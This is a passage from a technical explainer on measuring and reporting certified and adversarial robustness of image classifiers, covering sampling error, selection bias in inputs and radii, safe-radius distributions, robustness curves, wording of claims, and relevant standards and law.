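Near 66%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±9 percentage points for 100 images, ±3 for 1,000 and ±1 for 10,000. Applying the margin for 10,000 images to both ends of the standard network's range at 2/255 widens the range from 66.04–72.62% to about 65.1–73.5%. At that sample size, the undecided share of 6.58 points is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error, though the reverse would be true with 100 images.

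The formula is unreliable when every image gives the same result. If a verifier certifies all 100 images in a random sample, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a true share as low as about 97% would still produce such a sample one time in twenty. The formula also assumes that the images were chosen at random. Using the first 100 images in a file doesn't meet that assumption and can give misleading results, as De Palma's ImageNet figures showed.

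When an evaluator tests two networks on the same images, they should compare the results image by image. Suppose a verifier certifies 66 of 100 images for one network and 60 for the other. If the second network's 60 are all among the first network's 66, the results differ on six images, all certified only for the first network. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time. If instead 20 images are certified only for the first network and 14 only for the second, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so a report that gives only averages leaves out the strength of the evidence.

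### Easy inputs and a convenient radius

Selecting the inputs can change a result far more than sampling error does. If an evaluator drops the images that timed out at 2/255 and reports the certified share of the rest, the standard network scores 70.7% and the wide one 70.4%. Both scores go up, and the gap of nearly six points between them almost disappears.

The choice of images can also make a network look worse. For each of the six networks, the proposer of the competition benchmark chose two images that α,β-CROWN had settled within ten seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken longer and three on which it had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but 4.99% of the original 60,000 cases. As with the vision-transformer benchmark, this mix is suitable for comparing verifiers but not for estimating certified accuracy.

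An evaluator can also choose a radius that favors one network. Suppose that every image has a safe radius of 2.1/255 on network A, while on network B a quarter of the images have a safe radius of 1.5/255 and the rest have a safe radius of 6/255. At 2/255, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 75%. At 3/255, A's is zero and B's is still 75%. A developer who prefers A can truthfully report only the comparison at 2/255.

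Some benchmark designers set the difficulty after seeing the results of an attack. For one benchmark on electrical power networks, the designers adjusted the size of the permitted changes according to whether PGD could easily find a counterexample, and the finished benchmark withstands their simple PGD attack. This is a reasonable way to find hard problems for verifiers, but in a robustness report it would select the radii at which the evaluator's own attack fails. The evaluator should take the radius from the threat model and fix it before running any attack.

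### Distributions and curves

Bosman and colleagues estimate the safe radius of every input, which they call critical ε, and report the distribution of these radii, so they don't have to choose a single radius. For each image, they search a grid of 200 L∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399.

1. Run a complete verifier at two radii at once, dividing the remaining range into three equal parts.
2. If the verifier proves the larger radius safe, stop the query at the smaller one, because that radius must be safe too.
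3. If it finds an adversarial example at the smaller radius, stop the query at the larger one, because that radius must also be unsafe.
4. Repeat on the remaining range, and record the largest radius proved safe.

For example, if the true value is 0.0035, the verifier proves 0.003 safe and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, so the recorded value is 0.003. Timeouts and memory failures can widen the gap between the two numbers. On 12 small MNIST networks with ordinary training, this affected 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs, or about 2.7%.

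For 11 of the 12 networks, the safe radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An earlier study by J. Liu and colleagues had found approximately normal distributions for some networks. Bosman and colleagues also found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12, so they suggest that the distributions carry over to new inputs.

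The evidence for that suggestion is limited. Their Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With about 96 images on each side, the gap has to reach about 20 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a smaller difference that matters to a user. A fitted distribution is also a statistical model, so its prediction about an untested image is not a certificate.

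Safe radii for the same image were positively correlated across networks, though less strongly for test images than for training images. Some images that were easy to attack on one network needed a much larger change on another, so a list of "hard" images for one network is an unreliable guide to which images are hard for another.

Adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases, but most of the resulting distributions were not log-normal. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to give reliable distributions. Even on the small MNIST networks with ordinary training, the search averaged 3.5 hours of processor time per training image.

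Bosman and colleagues include only images that the network classifies correctly when unperturbed. The 12 networks' clean accuracies range from 75.7% to 99.6%, so two networks with similar distributions can have very different robust accuracies. Multiplying the share of included images above a given radius by the network's clean accuracy corrects for this.

Attacks that look for the smallest successful change, such as FAB, need only one run per image to give an upper bound on robust accuracy at every perturbation size. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against perturbation size until accuracy reaches zero.

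Scionis and colleagues found that rankings depend on the radius, and they show pairs of networks whose curves cross. In L2, two CIFAR-10 networks change order at a radius larger than the usual 0.5. In L∞, they saw only one crossing beyond the usual radius, between two ImageNet networks, so such crossings may be rare in L∞, at least among the 30 networks in the study.

The curves also depend on how long the attacks run. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image. As the budget grew, their AttackBench score for one ImageNet network in L2 rose from 96.74% to 97.91% and then to 98.42%. A higher score means a lower and more accurate curve, so a report should print the budget beside the curve.

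The most informative report combines both kinds of curve. Suppose a verifier and an attack give these results for four images.

| Image | Proved robust up to | Nearest failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misclassified without any change | 0 |
| 2 | 1/255 | 2/255 |
| 3 | 2/255 | 5/255 |
| 4 | 4/255 | 5/255 |

Robust accuracy on these images is exactly 75% at 1/255 and exactly zero at 5/255. At 3/255 it lies between 25% and 50%, because image 3 is undecided there. Unlike a single percentage, these figures show at which radii the evidence is conclusive and where more computation would help.

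### Wording that matches the evidence

| Overstatement | Wording that the evidence supports | What the overstatement leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The network is robust." | "These attacks found no adversarial example for 68% of the test images at this radius and query budget." | Other attacks may succeed |
| "Robust accuracy is 66.04%." | "The verifier proved 66.04% of the 10,000 test images robust and timed out on 6.58%." | Some undecided images may be robust |
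| "The standard network is more robust than the wide one." | "The verifier certified more images for the standard network, but the ranges for robust accuracy overlap." | One network may only be easier to verify |
| "The classifier is certified safe." | "For the listed images, no L∞ change of up to 2/255 alters the correct class, assuming exact arithmetic." | Other inputs, rounding and errors in the verifier |
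| "The system withstands adversarial attacks." | "The evaluation covered changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, and no rotations, stickers or other physical changes." | Attackers outside the threat model |

Attackers can overstate their results too. Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversarial example within a small L∞ distance does not refute a claim of robustness only to L2 changes of up to 1.5, unless its L2 size is also within that limit. An example outside the limit may still show that the defence has little practical value, but the report should describe it as a failure outside the stated threat model.

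If a paper reported 99% accuracy for a defence under attack and a later attack lowered the figure to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say that new papers should cite 80% when they compare against that defence. Citing 99% makes the earlier defence look better than it is, and testing with an outdated attack does the same for a new one.

### Standards and law

Cinà and colleagues cite the EU AI Act as one reason reliable tests matter, since a certification that rests on a faulty attack may be invalid. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their security measures must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples. Providers must also declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no norm, radius or minimum robust accuracy and does not require a mathematical proof.

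The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI 100-2, updated in 2025, classifies attacks on machine learning and ways to mitigate them. It can help an evaluator describe a threat model in standard terms, but it is voluntary guidance and does not require a proof of robustness.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the closest of the three to a standard for proofs, because it gives a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. An organisation that adopts it commits to using formal methods, but adoption is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. A claim that a system complies with Article 15 is therefore not evidence that anyone ran a verifier on it, and a reader who needs a certified accuracy has to ask for one.
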